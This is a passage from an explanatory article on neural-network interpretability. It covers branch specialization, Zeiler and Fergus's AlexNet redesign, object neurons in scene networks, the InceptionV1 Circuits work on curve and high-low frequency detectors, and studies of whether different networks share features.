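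So colour neurons and edge neurons tend to connect to different second-layer neurons even when nothing keeps them apart. A network with two branches probably separates colour from edges because few strong connections link the two. If so, a network with more branches should also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches and got one for fine black-and-white detail, one for medium detail that was mostly black and white, one for medium detail in colour, and one for coarse colour. This fits the prediction, though they judged the branches by eye.

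Deeper layers can specialize too, most clearly when a branch is a small part of its layer. In layer 3a of InceptionV1, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be below (32/256)⁹, or about 1 in 134 million. In layer 3b, all 30 neurons related to curves are in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons, for which the probability is below 1 in 10²⁰. People chose these categories after browsing the neurons, which makes such coincidences easier to find, but hardly enough to explain probabilities this small.

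A more serious concern is that both of these branches use larger filters (5-by-5) than neighbouring branches, and perhaps curves need large filters. Voss and colleagues reply that layers 3a and 3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale. If filter size were the whole explanation, the 5-by-5 branch of 3a should contain curve detectors and that of 3b should contain colour detectors, but the 3a branch has no curve detectors and the 3b branch has no colour detectors.

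AlexNet's later layers are also split between the cards, but the evidence there is much weaker. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters of neurons, each on one card, and admit that they may be seeing patterns in noise.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, object that earlier observations of branch specialization were only qualitative, and analyse how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces it. In their image-generating networks, separate branches came to represent an animal's fur, whiskers and spots. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports examples in deeper layers of InceptionV1 (4a to 4e), using learned directions instead of single neurons.

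### Pictures that led to a better network

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of AlexNet's neurons to improve the network. They first trained their own copy, which came within 0.1 percentage points of the published top-5 error. Then they looked at the first two layers and found two faults.

The first-layer filters matched either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. Some were "dead", with no clear pattern. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained artifacts that Zeiler and Fergus attributed to aliasing, which happens when a network samples a fine pattern at points too far apart to distinguish it from a coarser one.

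Suppose a first-layer filter moves across stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. Before ReLU, its output at successive pixels might be 1, 0.3, −0.8, −0.8, 0.3, and 1 again. AlexNet's filters move 4 pixels at a time, so the network only computes the output at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The values there are also 1, 0.3, −0.8, −0.8, 0.3, but spread over 20 pixels. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels could produce the same values, so the second layer cannot distinguish the two patterns from this filter's output. With a stride of 2, the fine stripes give 1, −0.8, 0.3, 0.3, −0.8, which the coarse pattern would not. In general, a stride of s pixels avoids this confusion only for waves longer than 2s pixels.

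Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width of the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the artifacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures. The error rates on ImageNet's validation photographs also fell:

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
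| AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus's copy | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more neurons in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Combining the predictions of five copies of the redesigned network gave a top-5 error of 15.3% on the test photographs, compared with 16.4% for five copies of AlexNet.

The pictures may not account for all of the 1.6 percentage point improvement, because the redesigned network also differs from AlexNet in other ways. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on one graphics card, so they could connect all the neurons in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet's split had kept apart. They also gave the second layer a stride of 2 and scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large during training. They made this last change after seeing that a few filters had come to dominate the first layer. They report no experiment that changes only the first layer,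 so we can't tell from their results how much that change contributed.

A stride of 2 also gives each first-layer neuron 110 × 110 = 12,100 positions instead of 3,025, and the layer needs about 62% more multiplications even though its filters are smaller. The extra positions and computation might have improved the accuracy even if aliasing had never been a problem.

Some of the artifacts in the second-layer pictures may come from the way the pictures are drawn rather than from the neurons' responses to photographs. A deconvnet sends signals back through the same strided filters that put a grid into optimized images, so these pictures are not entirely independent evidence of aliasing either.

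The pictures did help Zeiler and Fergus decide what to change. Out of AlexNet's many design choices, the pictures pointed to two and gave a plausible reason for changing each. But trial and error also worked. The last row of the table shows a further gain of 0.5 points from enlarging the middle layers, a change that was not based on any problem Zeiler and Fergus had found in the pictures.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

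ImageNet's labels are mostly names of objects, so AlexNet's neurons that respond to dogs are not very surprising. More surprisingly, Zhou and colleagues also found object detectors in their scene-trained copy, whose labels name only 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores.

They first checked which parts of a photograph the network needed to recognize a scene. They used photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least, and stopped when the network gave the wrong answer. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstore photographs.

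To find out whether single neurons detect such objects, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each neuron, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, with only the region responsible visible. The worker then had three tasks:

1. Describe in their own words what the images have in common.
2. Mark the images that don't fit the description.
3. Choose one of six categories for the description: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

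Zhou and colleagues added three images on which the neuron had a strongly negative score, and workers could submit their answers only if they marked all three as not fitting. A neuron's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the description the worker wrote. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues used only these to compare how common the six categories were.

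The fifth layer of the scene network had more object neurons than the fifth layer of the ImageNet network, which Network Dissection later confirmed. In the scene network, 15 neurons detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp neuron preferred a particular type of lamp, and the people neurons differed in the size of the people they detected or what those people were doing. In the ImageNet network, 15 neurons detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs.

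Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for which objects the network's neurons learn to detect. The first is that the network learns the objects that appear most often. Using 8,220 scene photographs with outlined objects, they found a correlation of 0.54 between how common an object is and how many neurons detect it. The second is that the network learns the objects that best distinguish scenes. They counted the kinds of scene for which each object was the most informative clue, and found a correlation of 0.84 between this count and the number of neurons. A wall appears in nearly every indoor photograph but does little to identify the room, so it makes sense that usefulness predicts the number of neurons better than frequency does, although the correlation doesn't prove that usefulness is the cause.

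The other 115 of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these neurons may represent textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning. So objects seem to be an important part of how this network represents scenes, but not the only part.

### A face neuron on live video

The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* in 2015, shows every neuron's activations while a person moves in front of a webcam. For the fifth layer, it displays a grid of 256 maps, each 13 by 13. Clicking on a map brings up optimized images for its neuron, the nine training images that activated it most, and deconvnet pictures. A researcher can hold up an object, turn it or cover half of it, and see at once whether the neuron still responds.

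The network is a close variant of AlexNet that Yosinski and colleagues trained themselves. It rescales activations after pooling, whereas AlexNet rescales them before. The network's weights come with the software, according to Yosinski's *deep visualization toolbox* page, which shows a neuron that responds to car wheels as an example.

Yosinski and colleagues' best-known discovery is neuron 151 in the fifth layer, which responds to faces. ImageNet has no category for faces, but many of its photographs contain them. The nine images that activated the neuron most all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions. It kept responding as people moved closer, turned or changed the lighting. Yosinski and colleagues also found neurons for text, flowers and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers. They suggest that the network detects such things because doing so helps it choose between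 ImageNet's categories. For instance, a face might make "sunglasses" more likely than "beetle".

Live testing is useful because it can reveal responses that a neuron's top images don't show. The nine top images for neuron 2 in the same layer are all dogs' faces, but on the webcam the neuron also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The optimized images partly showed this response.

The last three layers were less stable than the fifth. When the webcam showed a person and no object from ImageNet's categories, the output probabilities changed noticeably from moment to moment instead of staying low and steady, as one might expect. Camera noise alone was often enough to change them. Layers 6 and 7 were similarly sensitive, although many fifth-layer neurons gave stable responses to the same scene.

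### Is a butterfly neuron a butterfly detector?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet most closely and found its neurons as weakly selective as those in VGG-16 and InceptionV1. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Neuron 1199 in layer 6 looks like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed one. This precision of 98% is far above Zhou and colleagues' cut-off of 75%.

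But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs, though 60 photographs could never cover more than that. A better reason for doubt is that monarchs appear over the neuron's whole range of activations, including 72 photographs on which its activation is zero. When Gale and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms, about 99% of the photographs above it showed something else, partly because only 0.17% of all the photographs show monarchs. They conclude that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories.

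Gale and colleagues also showed people optimized images made with a learned image generator, and asked whether the images for each neuron had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for 59.3% of output neurons, but for only 4.3% of fifth-layer neurons, or about 11 of 256. They had told people to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron could have a clear meaning and still fail the test. Zhou and colleagues counted many object neurons, but their network had learned scenes and their workers judged pieces of real photographs, which may explain the difference.

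Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. Under one standard they consider, there must be a threshold at which the neuron is active on most photographs of the object and has more hits than false alarms.

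## What has been found inside InceptionV1, and how do its neurons combine?

Gale and colleagues tested neurons by checking which photographs activate them. A neuron's weights are a second kind of evidence, because they determine which neurons in the previous layer can raise or lower its activation. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere used both kinds in the Circuits project, a series of articles mostly about InceptionV1. Distill, the online journal that published the series, describes the aim as understanding each of the network's around 10,000 neurons and the connections between them.

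In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) open the series with three claims they call speculative. They propose that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They acknowledge that many researchers doubt even the first claim, and hope that studying a few neurons very carefully will help settle it.

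### Sorting 1,056 neurons into families

The project's survey of the first five layers of InceptionV1 sorts their 1,056 neurons into families with similar features. For each neuron, the researchers looked at its optimized image, its dataset examples, the neurons it takes input from and the neurons that use its output. They spent months on a few neurons and minutes on many others.

| Layer | Neurons | Typical families |
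|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges and stripes, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position, colour contrasts, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrasts |
| 3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, textures, absence of colour |
| 3b | 480 | Larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, crude heads |

*Distill*, an item about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that 85% of the first layer's neurons belong to two families, line detectors and colour-contrast detectors. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines. Later layers have more families, and each makes up a smaller share of its layer. The best-studied family, the curve detectors of layer 3b, has ten members, or 2% of that layer.

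By the second layer, some neurons detect an edge whichever side is bright. The filter (1, 0, −1) from earlier sections has an activation of 7 on pixels with brightness 9, 9 and 2, and an activation of 0 on pixels with brightness 2, 9 and 9. Its negative, (−1, 0, 1), has activations of 0 and 7 on the same two inputs. A second-layer neuron that adds the two activations has an activation of 7 on both inputs. The survey found that first-layer edge detectors almost always come in such opposite pairs.

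A neuron can also detect that something is missing. Nearly all the large weights of one neuron in 3a are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in the image lowers its activation. The neuron therefore responds to black-and-white images. This may be useful because some ImageNet categories probably contain more old photographs than others.

The survey's labels sometimes differ from those of Network Dissection. For instance, Network Dissection links 3b:372 most closely to cats. The survey describes it as a detector of left-pointing whiskers, which seems more plausible for a neuron so early in the network. Network Dissection's list of concepts may have no suitable label.

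The survey's families are partly a matter of judgment. The researchers suspect that some are real groups, but call many others categories of convenience. A good number of neurons, especially in layer 3b, don't fit any family. They respond to more than simple shapes but aren't yet specific to something like one part of an animal.

### How good is the evidence for curve detectors?

The ten curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. The project chose them because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubt, such as heads. They are also easy to test, because curves are simple to draw.

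The project's study of these neurons distinguishes four claims: curves cause them to activate, many kinds of curve do so, nothing else does, and together the neurons respond to curves in every orientation.

For the first claim, the researchers computed optimized images, and every one contained a curve, even with the diversity term, which favours differences between images. Photographs are less clear evidence. Many of those that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so the neuron could be detecting clocks. To check this, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in 3a by its weight to 3b:379, so a neuron with an activation of 5 and a weight of 2 contributes 10. Attribution is much less controversial here than for pixels, because the value of 3b:379 before ReLU is the sum of these contributions and a bias. The researchers then computed a picture of all the contributions together, and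 it showed the curve in the photograph.

To test the second claim, they drew curves with different orientations and radii. The best drawings raised a curve detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners produced weaker responses. When the researchers gradually rounded off a corner, the strongest response increased at every step, as they would expect if the neuron detects curves rather than any shape with the right orientation.

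In the drawings, some changes in orientation or radius that a person would barely notice shifted the neurons' activation by several standard deviations. The researchers therefore call the neurons fragile, and expect that changes to individual pixels could have an even larger effect.

The third claim, that the neurons have no other function, is the hardest to establish. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the opposite direction and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. The images that activated it strongly were nearly all curves, but strong activations are very rare. The neuron is active on only 11% of image patches, mostly weakly, and most of the patches labelled as curves activate it weakly or not at all. Gale and colleagues found the same pattern with the monarch butterflies.

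The researchers reply that weak activations have less effect on the rest of the network, so they weight each activation by its size. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on 9% of patches and of 200 on 1%. The weak activations are nine times as common, but they add only 0.9 to the neuron's average output, while the strong ones add 2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

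The researchers put the remaining 45% down to labelling errors and noisy images. Their attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated. This argument is somewhat circular, because the pictures use the neuron's own weights. The largest of those weights come from earlier curve and line detectors, so a picture may well contain a hint of a curve whatever activated the neuron.

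For the fourth claim, they took photographs that activate one curve detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the next one's rose. They also plotted each neuron's activation around a circle, in what they call a radial tuning curve. The ten neurons cover most orientations but leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves at two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder found more curve detectors in combinations of neurons.

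Curve detectors in neighbouring layers are less selective. Those in conv2d2 and 3a also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, but those in 3b do not. In layer 4a, dataset examples show that neuron 4a:406 responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, although it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

These experiments give much stronger evidence about what activates the curve detectors than about how much the network depends on them, because none of the experiments removes the detectors to see what the network loses.

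### A type of neuron nobody had predicted

The high-low frequency detectors are good evidence that researchers don't only find the features they expect. These fifteen neurons in 3a, 6% of the layer, respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. The researchers who worked through the early layers had not expected such neurons and were at first confused by them. Curve detectors, by contrast, are easy to guess at because biologists had already found them in animals.

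In photographs, the detectors often respond where a sharp object meets a blurred background, such as at the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that they also respond to changes in detail without such an edge, so they aren't simply boundary detectors. The researchers drew patterns with more detail on one side than the other and rotated them. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle.

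The next layer, 3b, uses high-low frequency detectors largely to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries. It takes about equal input from detectors for fine detail on the left and detectors for fine detail on the right, which makes sense because an object can be on either side of a boundary.

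### How to read a circuit from the weights

A neuron in a later layer computes a weighted sum, just as a first-layer filter does, except that its inputs are activations instead of pixels:

z(i, j) = b + Σ w(k, u, v) · a(k, i + u, j + v)

Here a(k, i + u, j + v) is the activation of neuron k in the previous layer at a nearby position, w is its weight at that position, b is the bias, and z is the value before ReLU. When the earlier neuron is active, a positive (excitatory) weight raises z and a negative (inhibitory) weight lowers it.

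To read a circuit, a researcher can:

1. Choose a neuron and rank the neurons in the previous layer by the overall size of their weights to it. (The survey uses the square root of the sum of squared weights.)
2. Find out what the top few detect, from their optimized images and dataset examples.
3. Draw each one's weights as a small grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.
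4. Work out from the grids which arrangement of features would give the largest sum.
5. Test the result on images, or by changing the weights.

The high-low frequency detectors make a good first example. Most of the strong inputs to 3a:110 fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right, and the other group has the reverse. The following numbers are invented, with one neuron for each group and a single row of positions:

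| Input neuron | Weight on the left | Weight in the middle | Weight on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects fine detail | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Detects coarse patterns | −4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose there is hair on the left and a blurred wall on the right. The fine-detail neuron has an activation of 3 on the left, and the coarse-pattern neuron has an activation of 3 on the right. If the other activations are 0 and there is no bias, the sum is 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 24. If hair covers both sides, the sum is 4 × 3 − 4 × 3 = 0. If the hair and the wall swap places, the sum is −24, which ReLU turns into 0. This neuron therefore detects fine detail to the left of coarse patterns.

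To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used a factorization method that summarizes many sets of weights as combinations of a few shared patterns. It produced one combination of neurons for fine detail and one for coarse patterns. Both responded to how detailed a drawn pattern was, but mostly not to the pattern's orientation. So the orientation of a high-low frequency detector comes from how its weights are arranged, not from its inputs. The exceptions seem minor. For example, one input in conv2d2 detects a contrast between textures, but it is weighted like the other fine-detail detectors.

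### Weights that pass through an intermediate layer

InceptionV1 often has a small intermediate layer between the neurons whose connection a researcher wants to study. This layer reduces hundreds of channels to a few before the larger filters are applied, which saves computation. Its neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers multiply the weights into the layer by the weights out of it and treat the result as a direct connection.

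Suppose neuron E connects to an intermediate neuron M with weight 0.5 and to another, N, with weight −1. M and N connect to the later neuron with weights 4 and 1. The combined weight from E to the later neuron is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 1.

This calculation leaves out the ReLU on the intermediate neurons. If E's activation is 1 and nothing else is active, N's value is −1, which ReLU replaces with 0. The later neuron then receives 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice what the combined weight predicts. Such errors can accumulate across several layers. The researchers who traced high-low frequency detectors back two layers say the approximation isn't a great description of the network's behaviour, but gives a reasonable idea of how one neuron would affect another.

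*Visualizing Weights* reports that in networks like InceptionV1, which average each channel over all positions after the last convolutional layers, the weights in those layers form horizontal bands. It would be hard to read an object's shape from a grid of weights in such a layer.

A large weight can have little effect if the earlier neuron is rarely active. More recent work on a transformer measured how individual connections between features affect the network's errors, and found both helpful and harmful connections of every size. Someone who reads only the largest weights can therefore miss parts of an important circuit. It's unclear how far this applies to the early layers of InceptionV1, where the largest weights often form very regular patterns.

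### Curves made from smaller curves

The curve detectors in 3b take most of their input from smaller curve detectors and line detectors in 3a. The weights between two curve detectors at the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve. At each point along the large curve, a small curve running in the same direction excites the later neuron. Small curves facing the opposite way inhibit it along the same path.

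When two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where they agree better. Olah and colleagues also found that the curve detectors feed into circle, spiral and 3D-shape detectors, as one would expect if the curve detectors do detect curves. There are also many small weights whose purpose they don't understand.

The weights for the different curve detectors are close to rotated copies of each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call such families equivariant, which means that transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the neurons:

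f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of the family's activations, and g is a transformation such as a rotation. For example, four detectors for curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees might have activations of 9, 1, 0 and 1. Rotating the image by 90 degrees should change the activations to 1, 9, 1 and 0, which are the same numbers shifted by one position. In a real network this holds only approximately, and some families have missing members.

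Rotated copies of a feature are most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, mirror images are more common, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left or right, probably because photographs often show animals facing either way but rarely upside down. Other families of neurons repeat a feature in different colours or at different sizes, and the different sizes are usually in different layers.

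These symmetries make circuits simpler to describe. High-low frequency detectors are a family of neurons that depend on orientation, built from inputs that respond the same way at any orientation. Other circuits do the reverse. For example, some neurons in 3b and 4a combine curve detectors at all orientations to detect circles. If the curves face away from the centre instead, the neuron detects what the researchers call an evolute.

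When both layers contain the same family of neurons, the weight between two members depends on how they are related. A neuron that detects a red centre with a contrasting surround gets excitatory input from earlier neurons that detect the same colours. Neurons for slightly different colours tend to inhibit it, and in later layers the weights from neurons for very different colours are near zero.

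Olah and colleagues chose some of these examples because their weights were unusually clean, so other circuits may be less tidy. They also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned families of neurons similar to those they had identified by eye in InceptionV1, including curves, boundaries and parted fur. This gives some reassurance that the families in InceptionV1 are real.

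### Is the car neuron made from wheels and windows?

OpenAI speculated in its announcement of Microscope that 4c:447 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237), and the weights support this. According to Olah and colleagues, the weights also show that 4c:447 responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. The version of their article with neuron numbers also links to a third input, 4b:491.

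This description is more specific than a list of parts, and anyone with the network and a photograph of a car can test it by turning the photograph upside down. The activation should fall if the neuron's weights work as described, but would change little if the neuron responded to wheels and windows anywhere.

But the weights only connect neurons, and the names "wheel" and "window" come from the neurons' pictures. If 4b:373 responded to any dark disc, 4c:447 would detect discs below panes of glass, and it would still be active mostly on cars in ImageNet photographs. A circuit can therefore support a neuron's name only to the extent that the names of its inputs are right.

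Layer 4c has what looks like a fairly pure car detector, but the next layer, 4d, spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since the network rarely has to distinguish a dog from a car in the same part of a photograph. In layer 4e, neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars.

### Dogs that face left and dogs that face right

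InceptionV1 has a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of them, it has two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. They inhibit each other at each step. The network then combines the two sets in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases."

An invented example shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing detector. Each detector passes on its own activation minus the other's, with negative values set to 0, and the last neuron adds the two results.

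| Photograph | L | R | L after inhibition | R after inhibition | Head neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Dog facing right | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Jumble of snouts, eyes and fur | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without inhibition, the last neuron would have activations of 9, 9 and 16, responding more strongly to the jumble than to either dog. The real circuit is less strict, because the later neurons also receive information about some parts of the head by more direct routes.

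The layout of the weights fits this account. Head detectors excite the neurons for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the step that combines the two directions, the regions with positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in about the same place either way.

The network could have used a simpler solution, counting how many of the eyes, snout and fur were present and ignoring their positions. Olah and colleagues say they were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate version.

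The names of these neurons need checking as well. The slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) discuss neuron 4b:409. Its dataset examples show dogs' heads, but the neuron could be detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimized image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which makes both alternatives less likely.

Olah also describes an ablation in which researchers removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence than the weights alone, because it shows that the network uses the neuron to classify animals facing the direction in its label. If the neuron were a general detector of dog parts, removing it should affect animals facing left just as much.

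### Setting the weights by hand

If researchers understand how a circuit works, they should be able to build one that does the same thing. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this for the curve detectors. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand instead of training it, then compared how its curve neurons and InceptionV1's responded to drawn curves. The responses were roughly the same across a range of radii and orientations.

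The design follows the circuit they had read from the trained weights. Edge detectors combine into detectors for short, crude lines, which combine into detectors for lines and small curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape the next neuron should detect. Olah describes a small Python program that fills in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

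Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, reports that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set them without looking at the original network. The researcher didn't have to choose each one separately, because most of the weights are rotated copies of others. Shah estimates that this reduces the number to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of about 1,000 parameters.

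This is the strongest test in the project because a vague or mistaken account of the circuit would probably not have produced working curve detectors. Optimized images and dataset examples are weaker evidence because it is easier to come up with an explanation that fits them after seeing them.

One limit of the test is that the hand-made neurons, according to Shah, are not robust to colours and textures, whereas those in InceptionV1 are largely unaffected by both. The researchers have therefore reproduced how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not how it does so in ordinary photographs. Some of the small unexplained weights may account for the difference.

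Second, two networks can give similar outputs for different reasons. The comparison shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. The evidence for that claim is the pattern in InceptionV1's trained weights.

### How much of InceptionV1 remains unexplained

In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". In the early layers, the share was about 80%. If that figure refers to the 1,056 neurons in the survey, about 850 of the 3,000 were in those layers, and the team understood less than a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network.

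Olah's figures count neurons but not the connections between them. A circuit with ten neurons in each of two layers has 100 pairs of neurons to explain, each with a grid of weights. Neurons with several meanings make this harder. Olah and colleagues note that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that researchers can't examine separately.

The work is also slow. The team says it understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, but it spent months on them instead of the week it expected. Olah conceded in the same talk that no one completely understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try.

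Research on vision models in 2025 and 2026 has extended parts of this picture, but it is still incomplete. In the deeper layers, where neurons often have several meanings, Bozoukov's learned directions may be a better unit of analysis than neurons. The patch experiments by Hesse and colleagues suggest that inhibition is important well beyond the early layers.

Language model researchers have automated much of the work of circuit tracing. One recent method uses gradients to find the neurons that affect a given output, and it identified a circuit of about 100 neurons that is enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. A similar search in InceptionV1 could find the neurons behind a particular classification much faster than a person can, though someone would still have to work out what those neurons detect.

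## Do other networks, and brains, contain the same neurons?

The months of work on InceptionV1's curve detectors are more useful if other networks have curve detectors too. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they call universality. If a strong version of this claim is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to start again with each network, and would do better to concentrate on a few models that matter to society.

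To support the claim that different networks form the same neurons, Olah and colleagues show examples of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They also saw a couple of low-level features form repeatedly in networks trained on scenes and in ones they trained from scratch. They call this evidence anecdotal. Both families of detectors come from early layers, so the examples are weak evidence about whether other networks have the same dog-head or car neurons.

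They also say that better evidence would come from studying a feature closely in one network, showing that the same feature appears in many others, and then showing that similar weights connect it to its neighbours. A high correlation between two neurons isn't enough, because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs. Most of the larger studies rely on correlation anyway, since a program can calculate it for millions of pairs of neurons.

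### Four copies of AlexNet

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested the simplest case, in which the networks differ only in their random starting weights. They trained four copies of AlexNet on ImageNet, without the original split between graphics cards. The copies were almost equally accurate, and their first guesses were correct for 58.7% to 58.8% of the validation photographs.

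Neuron 12 in one copy has no special relation to neuron 12 in another, so Li and colleagues compared every neuron with all the neurons in the same layer of another copy. For two neurons with activations a and b, they calculated the correlation over all validation photographs and positions:

r = average of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b), divided by (spread of a × spread of b)

The spread here is the standard deviation. If one neuron has activations of 0, 2 and 10 at three positions and another has 0, 1 and 5, their correlation is 1, although the first is twice as active. A third neuron with activations of 5, 1 and 0 has a correlation of −0.79 with the first.

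The table shows how many neurons in one copy had a match in another with a correlation above 0.5. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Layer | Neurons | Share with a match | Neurons with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% | 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 63% | 161 |
| 3 | 384 | 37% | 142 |
| 4 | 384 | 8% | 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 25% | 64 |

In total, about 35% of the neurons had a match. A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. So most neurons catalogued in one AlexNet have no close counterpart in the next copy.

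A neuron without a counterpart can still detect something that the other copy represents. Li and colleagues suggest that one copy might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which leaves one of the six without a partner. To look for such cases, they predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the activations in the other copy. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that each sum used only a few neurons.

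In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each neuron with an error of 0.235. The error was 0.170 without the penalty and 0.517 with the strongest penalty tested. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. Li and colleagues conclude that these two layers represent some features in single neurons and others in small groups. They also conclude that different copies have similar groups but split the features differently among the neurons within each group.

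The result for layers 3 to 5 is inconclusive. Even without the penalty, the errors there were 0.434 to 0.484, hardly better than with the strongest penalty. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the copies had learned different things or the fitting had gone wrong. A mild penalty lowered the error in layer 4 from 0.478 to 0.423, which is some evidence that the fitting had gone wrong.

### Networks trained on different tasks

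Copies of AlexNet might have the same neurons merely because they have the same design and the same labels to learn. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for neurons common to networks that differ in both. Their eight networks included a ResNet trained on ImageNet's labels, others trained without labels, CLIP, and three image generators. For each generator, the procedure was:

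1. Generate 1,600 images and record the activation map of every neuron in the generator.
2. Run the same images through a recognition network and record its activation maps.
3. Resize the maps to the same size and calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons, over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat this for the other recognition networks, and keep the generator's neurons that have a match in all of them.
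6. Group any of these neurons that are near-duplicates of each other.

This typically left around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of people holding a tench (a fish), these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. Unlike Network Dissection, this method doesn't require anyone to supply a list of concepts.

The researchers also used a generator to test what shared neurons represent. They lowered a neuron's activations and searched for the generator input that best fitted the new values. In one case, this removed the beer from a glass in the image. They also optimized several images for a single neuron that had seemed to respond to a hat, which showed that it was responding to the colour red.

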